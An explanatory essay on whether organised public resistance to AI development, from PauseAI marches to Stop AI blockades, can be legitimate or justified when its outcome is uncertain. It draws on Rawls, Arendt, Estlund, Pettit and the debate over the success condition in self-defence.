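# Whether organised public resistance to AI development can be legitimate when its outcome is uncertain

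## What is organised resistance to AI, and what would make it legitimate?

Organised resistance to AI is collective action to slow, stop or redirect the development of artificial intelligence against the wishes of its developers. It includes lawful action, such as marches, petitions, strikes and lawsuits, and illegal action, such as occupying a lobby or blocking an office door. Much of it targets frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other campaigns press governments and employers, or try to stop the data centres where AI models run.

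The movement is young and grew quickly in 2026. Two people attended the campaign group PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). In September 2026, tens of thousands signed up within days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and public warnings about human extinction. Signing up takes little effort, and street protests are still far smaller. Protesters don't know whether they will succeed or whether the harm they fear will ever come. How much this uncertainty should count against them depends partly on what they are asking for and what they do to get it.

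### Who resists, and what they ask for

PauseAI wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In PauseAI (2024), the proposed pause covered systems more powerful than GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The group also asked for a treaty between all UN member states and for an international agency, similar to the one for atomic energy, with the power to approve large training runs. PauseAI (2025) dropped GPT-4 from the headline demand and called the pause temporary, though it might become permanent. The group accepted in 2024 that such systems may be impossible to control, in which case it thinks nobody should ever train them.

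PauseAI's national branches mostly hold rallies and marches. About 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin on 1 November 2026, by the organisers' count (PauseAI Deutschland, *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel*, 2026). The French branch called a march for 14 November from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, a route that Boero linked to the branch's demand for a treaty (*Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*, 2026). A week later, hundreds walked from the BBC to Downing Street in London, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (*İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*). Mills put that crowd at around 1,000 and reported that PauseAI called it the group's largest rally to date (*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, 2026).

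Stop AI, a smaller group based around San Francisco, asks for much more. In its 2025 proposal, it called on governments to ban artificial general intelligence permanently, destroy every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4, and ban AI-generated images, video, audio and text. The proposal would later lower the legal limit on training so far that the ban would cover almost any neural network in use. Stop AI concedes that doing this quickly could bring down infrastructure, but prefers that to extinction. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), most of the AI safety movement has traditionally worked with companies, research centres and think tanks, whereas Stop AI openly favours civil disobedience.

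The Ban RSI campaign has a narrower target. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems. The campaign's preferred rule would prohibit large AI companies from using any AI more powerful than today's to help with AI research, ideally under an international treaty (Ban RSI, 2026). Companies could still build stronger models, but they would have to add safeguards against using them for AI research, even inside the company, much as they now add safeguards against hacking. They would also have to have testers attack the safeguards to show that they hold. Safety research would be exempt where it clearly doesn't make AI more powerful.

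AI already helps to build AI, and the campaign treats the danger as a matter of degree. It sets the limit at today's level because people are still essential to the research, though it doesn't expect them to remain so. The campaign says that under the rule, progress would continue at its current pace but stop getting faster. That seems plausible but not certain, since a company might still speed up by running many more copies of today's models.

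Ban RSI calls its proposal a first step. Someone has to go first, because everyone loses if every company and country waits for the others. The campaign asks OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals to announce a verifiable plan to refrain from RSI, which could include lobbying for legislation and urging competitors to follow, but it doesn't ask any company to pause alone. The ban is also a first step towards a full, coordinated pause, which the campaign would rather have straight away but considers harder to win. To people who worry about China, it replies that China can already steal American progress easily, and that companies will never have time to secure their systems unless they slow down. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks speed protects an American lead, but it gives much less reason to think that China would stop too.

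The campaign held a rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that over 100 people came, with worries ranging from a financial bubble to companies doing their own research with models they can't control. The campaign has planned another rally for 7 December at the State Capitol in Sacramento.

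Opponents of data centres usually want to stop or delay construction at a particular site. They object to the electricity and water it would use and the fumes from its generators. Waging Nonviolence's *10 reasons to resist AI* counts at least 142 such groups in 24 American states, and cites a report that local campaigns cost technology companies $156 billion in 2025 by stopping or delaying projects. Waging Nonviolence is an outlet for activists, and the $156 billion includes delays as well as cancellations, so the figure is a better guide to how much construction people contested than to how much they prevented.

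Workers and artists want a say in how others use AI on them or their work, but they seldom ask for AI development to end. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly over the studios' use of AI, and won contract terms that limit it. In March 2026 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. PauseAI also endorsed it. Artists have organised over copyright, jobs and creative control, as IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) reports. Some people in this camp refuse to use AI at all. Two sympathetic critics, Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu, argue in Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* that abstaining leaves vulnerable communities without tools that privileged people already have, and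 without the knowledge to hold AI to account.

Student groups tend to combine several of these complaints. Some have formed "Luddite clubs" in high schools. Others took part in a series of actions across more than 20 states in August 2026, calling on politicians to "Dump Big Tech".

The larger marches draw on many of these groups. Hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July 2026, according to *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026). Hundreds more joined the March Against the Machines in London on 5 December, according to a socialist newspaper's report, *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026). Pull The Plug, one of the London march's organisers, asks for democratic oversight and regulation in *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, arguing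 that governments and technology companies should not decide about AI alone.

Organised opponents of AI belong to different groups with different objections, so an argument that justifies one group's conduct may not justify another's. Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, reports that on the same November day that protesters in San Francisco warned of extinction, a crowd at the Nasdaq building in New York was angry about pension funds and military contracts.

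### From petition to blockade

The methods run roughly from the mildest to the most disruptive:

- signing a public statement, as Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton did in October 2025 when they called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe (Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) has the story)
- marching or holding a rally
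- boycotting AI products
- suing a developer, or fighting a data centre before local officials
- striking
- fasting outside a company's office, as one 22-year-old was doing at Anthropic in early December, according to Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*
- occupying a building
- blocking its doors, for which police arrested four people at Anthropic on 19 November, as described by Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*.

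The order is only rough, because a lawful act can do more damage than an unlawful one. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, is that a legal strike by ambulance workers may have far worse consequences than minor vandalism.

### Four questions about a single act

Disputes about protest often confuse four questions. The first is whether an act is legal, which statutes and courts decide. The second is whether it is justified, meaning that sufficient moral reasons support it, all things considered. The third is whether it is legitimate, meaning that it stays within what people may rightfully do to one another in politics, so that even its opponents have a duty to tolerate it. The fourth is whether it is effective, meaning that it brings the protesters' aim closer.

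On 10 August 2026, for example, more than 30 student activists entered the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. They unfurled a banner and held signs, some reading "OpenAI bought my Senator". After two hours, police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. The climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT organised the occupation.

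The police say the occupation was illegal, although an arrest is not a conviction. It still has a decent claim to legitimacy. The students acted openly, stayed briefly and accepted the risk of arrest, and someone who wishes OpenAI well could think that a democracy should tolerate a two-hour sit-in in a lobby. A critic could answer that the people who work there never agreed to host it. The sit-in did not end OpenAI's lobbying, and any influence on public opinion would be hard to trace. Whether it was justified also depends on the alternatives. One organiser, Raya Gupta, complained that technology companies keep buying elections. The students had less reason to rely on elections if she is right, but they passed over lawful options if she is wrong or exaggerating.

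Legitimacy and justification are the two most easily confused terms. Someone who believes that a pause on AI would delay medical discoveries and lead to deaths may well judge PauseAI's marches unjustified, but would still have a duty to tolerate the marchers.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The word "uncertain" also covers several things. First, nobody knows whether the feared harm will come. Protesters gathered at Downing Street in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, a warning at the centre of IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026). There is no series of past cases to check such a figure against, so it is best read as an informed person's judgement. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot that 10% was somewhat optimistic if development continues, but that he expected humanity to survive because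 people will see the danger and stop. The doubt is much smaller for some of the other groups, because what they object to already exists, such as a gas-powered data centre beside a family's home.

Whether resistance will succeed is a separate question. Stop AI admits in its proposal that peaceful civil disobedience "may not work", but argues that it is worth trying if the alternative is that everyone dies. This argument assumes an answer to the question about harm. It also leaves open what protesters may ask other people to bear for an effort that is unlikely to succeed.

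Resistance might also leave the world worse off than if nobody had acted. PauseAI discusses this risk at length in *Mitigating pause failures*, which includes a passage in which Nora Belrose describes what could happen if governments paused the training of AI models but let chips keep improving. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years, it will be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. If a government then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use that whole gain immediately, and AI capabilities could leap. People in the field call the stored-up gain a hardware overhang. PauseAI calls the concern serious, though it also sees strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely, and it wants the pause to cover relevant improvements in computing as well.

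In this scenario the campaigners win their pause, and the pause causes the harm. Backfiring is therefore a separate risk from failing, and a campaign that is likely to succeed can still backfire. The objection that protest is futile needs a different answer from the objection that it is dangerous.

### Rawls on civil disobedience

Most discussions of whether resisters may break the law start from the American philosopher John Rawls. He defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law, committed to change laws or government policies. "Conscientious" means that people act deliberately and from sincere principle. To count as public, Rawls thought, they should act openly and warn the authorities in advance. He also expected them to accept the legal consequences, as evidence that they respect the rule of law in general. Philosophers now often use the term "uncivil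 disobedience" for principled lawbreaking that falls outside these limits, for instance because it is covert, violent or evasive.

The definition fits AI protest with a little adjustment. No law orders companies to build AI, so protesters break laws they don't object to, such as those against trespass. Philosophers call this indirect civil disobedience, and Rawls accepted it. Rawls wrote about protest against governments, whereas AI protesters often target companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several later writers count private bodies such as banks, universities and laboratories among the proper targets.

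Meeting the definition does not make an act justified. Rawls assumed a society that is nearly just, whose members have a general moral duty to obey the law, and on that assumption he set three conditions for breaking it:

1. The protest targets a serious and long-standing injustice, and appeals to principles of justice that are widely accepted in the society.
2. It is a last resort. Protesters need not repeat lawful methods for ever, but past attempts must have shown the majority to be immovable or apathetic.
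3. The protesters coordinate with other minority groups that have similar grievances, so that the overall level of disobedience stays within bounds and the groups do not undermine one another.

A reasonable chance of success underlies the first condition, though the list does not include it separately, because Rawls thought a majority was more likely to give way when everybody could recognise the injustice.

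## Why should moral decisions about AI not be left to the companies that build it?

Rawls made lawbreaking hard to justify because he thought the majority in a nearly just society has some right to decide. But no electorate has voted on how fast to build AI, how much risk of catastrophe to accept, or which values to train into the models. A few companies decide most of these questions. If they have no special right to do so, the people who resist them aren't overriding a democratic choice about AI, although they may still break laws that a majority made.

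The companies' own leaders say they should not decide alone. In November 2025, a CBS interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had elected him and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Fortune, 2025). He has since said that power became concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not be "just made by AI labs". In August, he said the right approach was "for people to deeply control the future" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears*, 2026).

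These remarks may be sincere, but a chief executive can believe that society should have more say and still go on making the decisions. Political philosophy offers three arguments against leaving those decisions to the companies, which concern conscience, authority and domination. All three depend on who actually holds the power, but they support different kinds of action, and a reply that defeats one may not defeat the others.

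### Who controls the developers

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that one of Anthropic's five classes of shares consists of a single share, which the seven co-founders own through a holding company. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all shareholder decisions, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other stock. Public investors split the remaining 49.9%. Anthropic warned them in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. The single share follows the public vote only if most of the founders can't agree, and it disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

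A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, picks four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The trustees own no Anthropic stock and take no share of its profits, and Anthropic describes them as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. They also choose their own successors, under an agreement that isn't public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

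Employees have a small part too. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), reports that for one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice and put it to a staff vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, is to sit on that committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, stock exchange rules would normally require an independent committee, but the trust's power exempts Anthropic.

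A nonprofit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint and remove all the company's directors. Not For Private Gain's *November update* points out that only the foundation can appoint directors, but others can also remove them. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. Ordinarily, though, Altman or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal group. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, Stokel-Walker reports, although the safety committee's chair does not.

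Elon Musk has rights to about 42% of the cash flow of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and controls more than 80% of SpaceX's votes, according to *The governance of dual class firms* (2026).

Formal powers can also be hard to use. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about safety, so the episode is not a clear test of whether a board can intervene on safety grounds. The wider record is discouraging but very short. Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by the Harvard law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, counts only three companies that have ever let guardians of a mission override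 investors. One ended in spectacular failure, and another had already been through one severe crisis.

### Conscience

Henry David Thoreau, the American essayist, spent a night in jail in 1846 for refusing to pay tax to a government that permitted slavery and was at war with Mexico. In *Resistance to Civil Government* (1849), he asked whether citizens must ever surrender their conscience to the legislator and, if so, why they have one.

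The political theorist Hannah Arendt reached a related conclusion by thinking about people who served the Nazi state. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), Arendt argued that only children obey. An adult who carries out a policy supports it, so the right thing to ask such a person is why they gave their support. Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

1. People are morally responsible for what they take part in or support.
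2. They cannot pass that responsibility to whoever is in charge, however wise or lawful that person may be.
3. People who build AI, fund it or pay for it take part in its development or support it.
4. So each of them must judge whether the work is wrong, and should withdraw if they conclude that it is seriously wrong.

Arendt thought that rulers are helpless without the support of many other people. This applies most clearly to employees. The revolt at OpenAI supports this, even though the staff used their power to restore a chief executive rather than to restrain one. Her point also applies to investors, since anyone who bought shares in Anthropic's flotation gave the company money and almost no instructions.

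The argument applies much less to someone who has no job at an AI company, no shares and no subscription, because such a person has little to withdraw. Thoreau denied that people have a duty to devote themselves to ending even an enormous wrong, and asked only that they wash their hands of it. In places his essay goes further, saying that people should break a law that requires them to be the agent of injustice to someone else, and act as friction against the machine. But few laws require anybody to help build AI. Arendt later complained, in *Civil Disobedience* (1970), that people who act on conscience are concerned with the purity of the self rather than with the state of the world, and she thought conscience a poor foundation for collective action.

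Mei and Broyde (2025) make a similar legal argument in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, drawing on early Protestant political thought to defend a right to resist algorithmic systems that intrude on conscience. People could invoke this right before any harm occurs, as long as there is a credible threat of interference. But they mainly have in mind systems that do the work of government, such as allocating benefits or judging immigration claims, and by resistance they mean refusing to submit to such a system. The right would help a tenant who doesn't want an algorithm to decide a housing application, but it wouldn't obviously help someone who wants to stop a company from training a model.

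People can also build AI out of conscience. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that Amodei's father died only a few years before a cure for his disease arrived, and gives this as one reason for feeling the urgency of AI research personally. If everyone must follow their own conscience, an engineer who thinks like this has as much right to stay as a colleague has to resign.

### Authority

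One argument against leaving these decisions to developers is that, even if they know best, this doesn't give them the authority to decide. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund separates three claims: some answers to political questions are better than others, some people are better at finding them, and those people are therefore entitled to rule. Estlund is willing to grant the first two but denies that the third follows. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a doctor may know which operation you need but can't force you to have it.

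Estlund's reason is that nobody may rule over others without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. ("Reasonable" is a simplification: Estlund says "qualified", and leaves some room to argue about who counts.) People can reasonably disagree about who the moral experts are, so moral expertise cannot provide the justification. For AI, this gives:

1. Developers make moral decisions for other people, such as what chance of catastrophe is worth accepting for faster medical progress.
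2. Anyone who makes such a decision for others needs a right to make it, as well as a good answer.
3. Superior knowledge doesn't provide that right.
4. A seat on a company's board doesn't provide it either, unless the people who filled the seat could speak for everyone affected.
5. So the developers have no right to make these decisions for everyone.

At Anthropic, the chain of appointments leads back to seven founders and to trustees who choose one another, and the public has no part in it. In its filing, quoted by KSL, Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may well be true, but Estlund would still ask what gives them authority over others. OpenAI has a thin connection to the public, because its safety committee's explicit power to halt a release comes from an agreement with California's elected attorney general. But the attorney general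 was setting conditions on a corporate restructuring, not authorising OpenAI to choose a level of risk for everyone else.

The second step is the most open to challenge. Estlund was writing about states, which issue commands and punish people who disobey, and Anthropic doesn't command the public to do anything. A defender of the company could say that training a model is like driving a car, which puts other people at some risk but doesn't require every pedestrian's permission. The best answer is that the size of the risk matters, and so does whether people can avoid it. Villagers who live below a dam have good reason to ask who allowed it, even if the engineer is the best in the country. The argument from authority therefore depends on some view about the harm. It is strong if frontier AI is more like the dam, but if frontier AI is more like the car, developers need only follow the ordinary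 rules.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a case against leaving these decisions to companies that doesn't depend on the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic trains its models on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. Abiri (2024) argues in *Public Constitutional AI* that by choosing those principles, Anthropic makes political choices on behalf of the public and asks the public to trust it. Abiri would instead have citizens draft the constitution through hearings and citizens' assemblies, and would require developers to use it in training every frontier model in the jurisdiction.

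Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds that good performance is no substitute for authorisation. Social media platforms gave more people a voice than ever before, but the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Meta responded with an Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions much as a court would. Abiri thinks such a body can make the decisions fairer but can't explain why Meta should hold the power at all. Much the same seems true of Anthropic's trust.

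Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean that people believe power is rightful. A company could earn that belief through clever publicity, and the public could withhold it unfairly. Abiri's work helps explain why people resist private power over AI, but showing that they are right to resist requires a further argument.

The journalist Garrison Lovely has a more radical complaint, about how AI companies consult the public. Anthropic and a nonprofit once convened around 1,000 Americans to help revise the constitution of Anthropic's model. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist, and then decide for themselves what to do with the answers. Lovely is also sure that no public would vote to build a machine meant to replace human labour, but this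 is a guess because no country has held such a vote.

### Domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit discusses a slave whose master is kind. The master never interferes, but could start tomorrow, so the slave has to live by the master's goodwill. Pettit calls this domination: being subject to a power to interfere in your life that doesn't have to answer to you. A similar argument about AI would be:

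1. People are free only if they don't have to rely on someone else's goodwill.
2. They do have to rely on it when someone can interfere in their lives and they have no control over whether or how that happens.
3. Frontier developers have this kind of power over the public, or soon will.
4. So the developers dominate the public, even if they use their power well.

Pettit's objection therefore applies even to companies with good intentions. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's trust is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve on it, and Pettit objects to relying on character. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar case against Amodei. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere about the dangers, but that the company can revise its safeguards whenever they get in its way. For example, Anthropic has promised outside evaluators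 the same sort of access its employees have, whereas banks, Karpf observes, host supervisors only because governments force them to. On Pettit's account, a check that a company can cancel doesn't end domination. It may still be worth having, since evaluators can discover things that governments and protesters then act on.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson extends this line of thought to companies in *Private Government* (2017). She argues that employers govern their workers, because they give orders and punish disobedience, and she calls this government "private" because workers have no say in it. She doesn't think that workers' freedom to quit makes it any less of a dictatorship. The staff vote on a single Anthropic director gives workers far less say than Anderson wants them to have, and it takes place only if a board committee decides to hold it.

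Anderson's book is about people who take orders at work, and most people take no orders from Anthropic. But the public can't escape dangerous AI the way an unhappy employee can leave for another job.

The argument is weakest on whether developers "interfere" with the public in Pettit's sense, which covers deliberate interference and conduct we could call negligent, but not sheer accidents. Some powers of AI companies clearly qualify. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that companies could use their products to "brainwash" their huge numbers of users. It's less clear that a company dominates you by building something that might escape its control. Going ahead despite a known danger looks more like negligence than accident, but people will disagree about whether the company's precautions were adequate. So the argument suits Pull The Plug, which objects to companies and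 governments deciding alone, better than it suits protesters whose only fear is extinction.

Pettit's remedy for domination is to put power under the control of the people it affects, mainly through law and chances to contest decisions. This requires AI developers to be accountable, but it doesn't necessarily require an end to AI development. Handing everything to a government would not be enough either. Amodei told CBS that a single government could abuse the technology just as easily as a single company could, and suggested some kind of joint oversight by elected governments, which would be "the work of years". Lovely, who quotes the exchange, notes that Amodei has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year.

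### The companies' replies

A developer can say that it obeys the law, and that voters chose the government that makes the law. This is a good reply to the argument from authority, because legislators know about AI and choosing to wait is also a decision. It also weakens the argument from domination, to the extent that the government could actually step in. It does not answer the argument from conscience, since slavery was legal when Thoreau withheld the tax.

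The strength of this reply depends on whether the law is keeping up, and Amodei doesn't think it is. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he has called for mandatory testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. When a chief executive thinks the law lacks badly needed rules, the company's obedience to the law is weak evidence of public consent. Karpf adds that Anthropic asks for the kinds of regulation that would give it an advantage. If companies write their own rules, they are partly giving themselves the permission that is supposed to come from the government.

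Companies can also point out that customers choose their products. Altman presents wide access as the alternative to a future in which a few companies hold the power, and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that everyone should be able to use AI as much as they need. Customers who can switch to a rival have some power over a company, which partly answers the argument from domination. But somebody who uses a chatbot to understand a medical bill hasn't agreed to the risks the company takes with its next model, and neither have people who never use AI. People also still depend on the company's goodwill if it can change the terms of access.

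Amodei says that AI companies have the greatest expertise in using frontier models, and outsiders would be foolish to ignore it. Estlund's argument allows for this expertise, so Amodei's point doesn't directly rebut it. But shutting experts out would make decisions worse, which should matter to Estlund, who defends democracy partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would. Conscience allows you to defer to an expert about how likely a model is to deceive its testers, but if you also defer about whether the risk is worth taking, you give up your moral judgement. Some of the public's ignorance is also the companies' doing. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well they are governed because they don't have to publish much.

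The reply that carries most weight with many developers is that someone worse would build it. Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The reasoning is roughly:

1. Other people will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. Some of them would be more reckless than us, or more tyrannical.
3. If we stay at the front, we can make the outcome better, for instance by getting rivals to compete on safety.
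4. So we would do more harm by abstaining.

This is a reply to the argument from conscience. If a worse developer takes your place when you leave, leaving doesn't free you from blame. Arendt heard something similar from officials who said they kept their posts to prevent worse, and answered that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil. Her warning is shrewd, but it doesn't show that abstaining is always better. The comparison is also harsh on someone who expects AI to cure most major diseases and doesn't regard building it as an evil.

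A better objection is that the first premise is partly self-fulfilling, because every company in the race can say the same about the others, and each speeds up the rest by taking part. Amodei accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse. Karpf replies that Anthropic is winning that race, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay its stock market listing. There is a little evidence for the third premise, because Altman and Musk both responded favourably when Amodei proposed in September that the industry slow down. But the whole argument depends on how fast the other companies would have moved if Anthropic had never existed, and nobody knows that.

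Even if all the premises are true, they give a reason to prefer Anthropic to a worse developer, not a right for the company to decide for everyone. There may be an exception for emergencies. If a bus driver collapses, a passenger can grab the wheel without holding a vote first. But the passenger should give up the wheel when a qualified driver arrives, and has a weaker excuse if they helped to cause the emergency. Being subject to a better developer's power is still domination, although anyone forced to choose would have reason to care which developer held that power.

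The reply is a serious objection to demanding that one company stop while the others carry on. It has much less force against PauseAI's treaty or Ban RSI's rule for all large AI companies, because if everybody stops, no worse developer takes over. Amodei also wants coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments, but to slow progress rather than halt it. Amodei and these campaigns therefore disagree largely about how much to restrain AI development and whether anyone can verify that China and others comply. A blockade of a single company is harder to defend against this objection, unless it also puts pressure on governments or the rest of the industry.

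### Who may interfere

Even if the arguments succeed and the developers have no right to make these decisions, it doesn't follow that anyone in particular may take the decisions away from them, or that any means of doing so is acceptable. If a man wrongly takes charge of his aunt's estate, his cousins can complain, refuse to cooperate and go to court, but a cousin who breaks in and takes the silver does not become the rightful executor. Estlund's question about who made you boss applies to that cousin too. The claims that protesters have a better mandate than the companies and that coercive protest is a fair response to domination each need a separate argument.

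People also have some protection from interference even when they act wrongly. Jeremy Waldron argued in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981) that a right to choose would be worth little if others could step in whenever someone chose badly. AI researchers have rights of this kind, such as the right to enter their place of work, and they keep at least some of them even when their company has too much power.

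The arguments do establish that AI development isn't the companies' private business. A company can't reasonably answer a petition, a march or a demand for an explanation by saying that the decision belongs to it alone. That is enough to defend most of what PauseAI's branches do, but not to defend blocking a door.

Relying too heavily on the companies' lack of a mandate is also risky, because they might get one. A legislature or a referendum could approve rapid AI development, with proper oversight and open debate. Someone who objected only to how the companies made the decision would then have to accept the result. A protester who fears extinction would presumably keep protesting but would need a different argument.

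## Must resistance be likely to succeed in order to be justified?

A protester can have a good complaint against an AI company and very little hope of stopping it. Some philosophers accept a success condition, under which resistance that harms or burdens others is justified only if it has a reasonable chance of achieving its aim. Stop AI, which admits that its methods may not work, would then owe an explanation to the people its blockades inconvenience. It's less obvious that someone holding a placard on a pavement owes one.

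### From war to self-defence

The condition that resistance be likely to succeed comes from just war theory, a centuries-old body of thought about when and how countries may fight. Under it, a country may go to war only if it has a reasonable prospect of success. In *Against the Odds* (Blog of the APA, 2024), Gerald Lang takes this to mean a prospect that is "not very low". International law has no such rule and lets a country under armed attack defend itself whatever the odds. The case for the condition is moral. Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) says that a war without reasonable hope of success destroys things to no purpose.

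Requiring that resistance be likely to succeed has a troubling implication, which Lang takes seriously. A small country could be justified in fighting back against a weak invader but not against a strong one. Similarly, an AI developer could make resistance to it unjustified simply by becoming rich and powerful enough.

Lang answers that war puts other people's lives at risk. Soldiers fight because their commanders order them to, and civilians die whether or not they wanted to fight. A leader who fights a hopeless war wastes their lives, whereas someone who stands up to a bully in the street mainly risks being beaten up.

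This seems to leave individuals free to fight hopeless battles of their own, but the usual account of self-defence makes that hard to explain. The philosopher Daniel Statman set out the puzzle in *On the Success Condition for Legitimate Self-Defense* (2008). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Harming an attacker is justified as self-defence only if the harm is necessary to prevent the attack.
2. Harm that can't prevent the attack can't be necessary to prevent it.
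3. So a victim who is sure to lose may not harm the attacker.
4. But surely she may.

*Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition* (Steinhoff 2015) quotes an example from Statman in which five men are about to rape a woman who has two bullets in her gun. Shooting two of them probably won't frighten off the rest and may make them crueller. The success condition, which permits resistance only if it is likely to succeed, would make shooting morally forbidden as well as unwise. It would also condemn the Jews of the Warsaw ghetto who took up arms in April 1943, almost certain that they would die. Husak (2018) points out an even stranger implication in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*. If it is wrong for a victim to scratch her killer's arm, a friend who is watching may not help her do it and perhaps ought to hold her back.

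### Statman's answer and Uniacke's

Statman keeps the success condition but changes what counts as success. An attacker threatens the victim's honour as well as her body, because he treats her as a mere object. Even if she cannot save her life, she can protect her honour by fighting back, which shows that she is not an object. The ghetto fighters met the condition in this way, and one of their leaders said that the struggle was for "three lines in history".

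Several philosophers have attacked this answer. Hereth (2022), in *Honorable Survivors*, argues that if victims who don't fight lose their honour, Statman's view insults rape survivors and the Jews who went to the death camps without resisting. If they keep it, they didn't need to fight to protect it, so protecting it can't justify fighting. Bowen, in *Necessity and Liability*, asks why a victim would have to hurt someone to affirm her honour if a harmless act would do. Flanigan (2023), in *Futile Resistance as Protest*, adds that we don't normally let people answer a grave insult with serious violence, so a threat to honour seems too slight to justify the victim's violence.

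Statman's answer also makes the success condition very easy to meet, because he thinks that people who resist with determination necessarily succeed in reaffirming their honour, however hopeless their position. A protest group could likewise define its aim as "taking a stand" and succeed every time. That success may be a good reason to protest, but it is a poor justification to offer a stranger who lost a day's pay because of the protest.

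Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, instead distinguishes war from personal self-defence. On this view, war requires a reasonable prospect of success because political leaders have authority and are responsible for others. Individuals who defend themselves are not in that position, so they can be justified in fighting even when their chances are low. But in a passage that Husak quotes, Uniacke holds that people who believe their force can't fend off the threat to any extent cannot justify it as self-defence.

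Uniacke's view explains the difference between a general and a lone victim better than Statman's does, because it doesn't require victims to have any honour at stake. But it leaves the completely hopeless case unsolved. Steinhoff would solve it by dropping the success condition for self-defence. He imagines a killer who has decided to stab Sally exactly 20 seconds after throwing her to the ground. Sally grips his wrist with all her strength, but he pushes harder and stabs her when he planned to. Her resistance changed nothing, yet it would be odd to deny that she was defending herself. Even this very permissive view gives bystanders some protection, because Steinhoff still thinks that defenders must not use more force than they reasonably need, mainly so that they don't harm innocent people by mistake.

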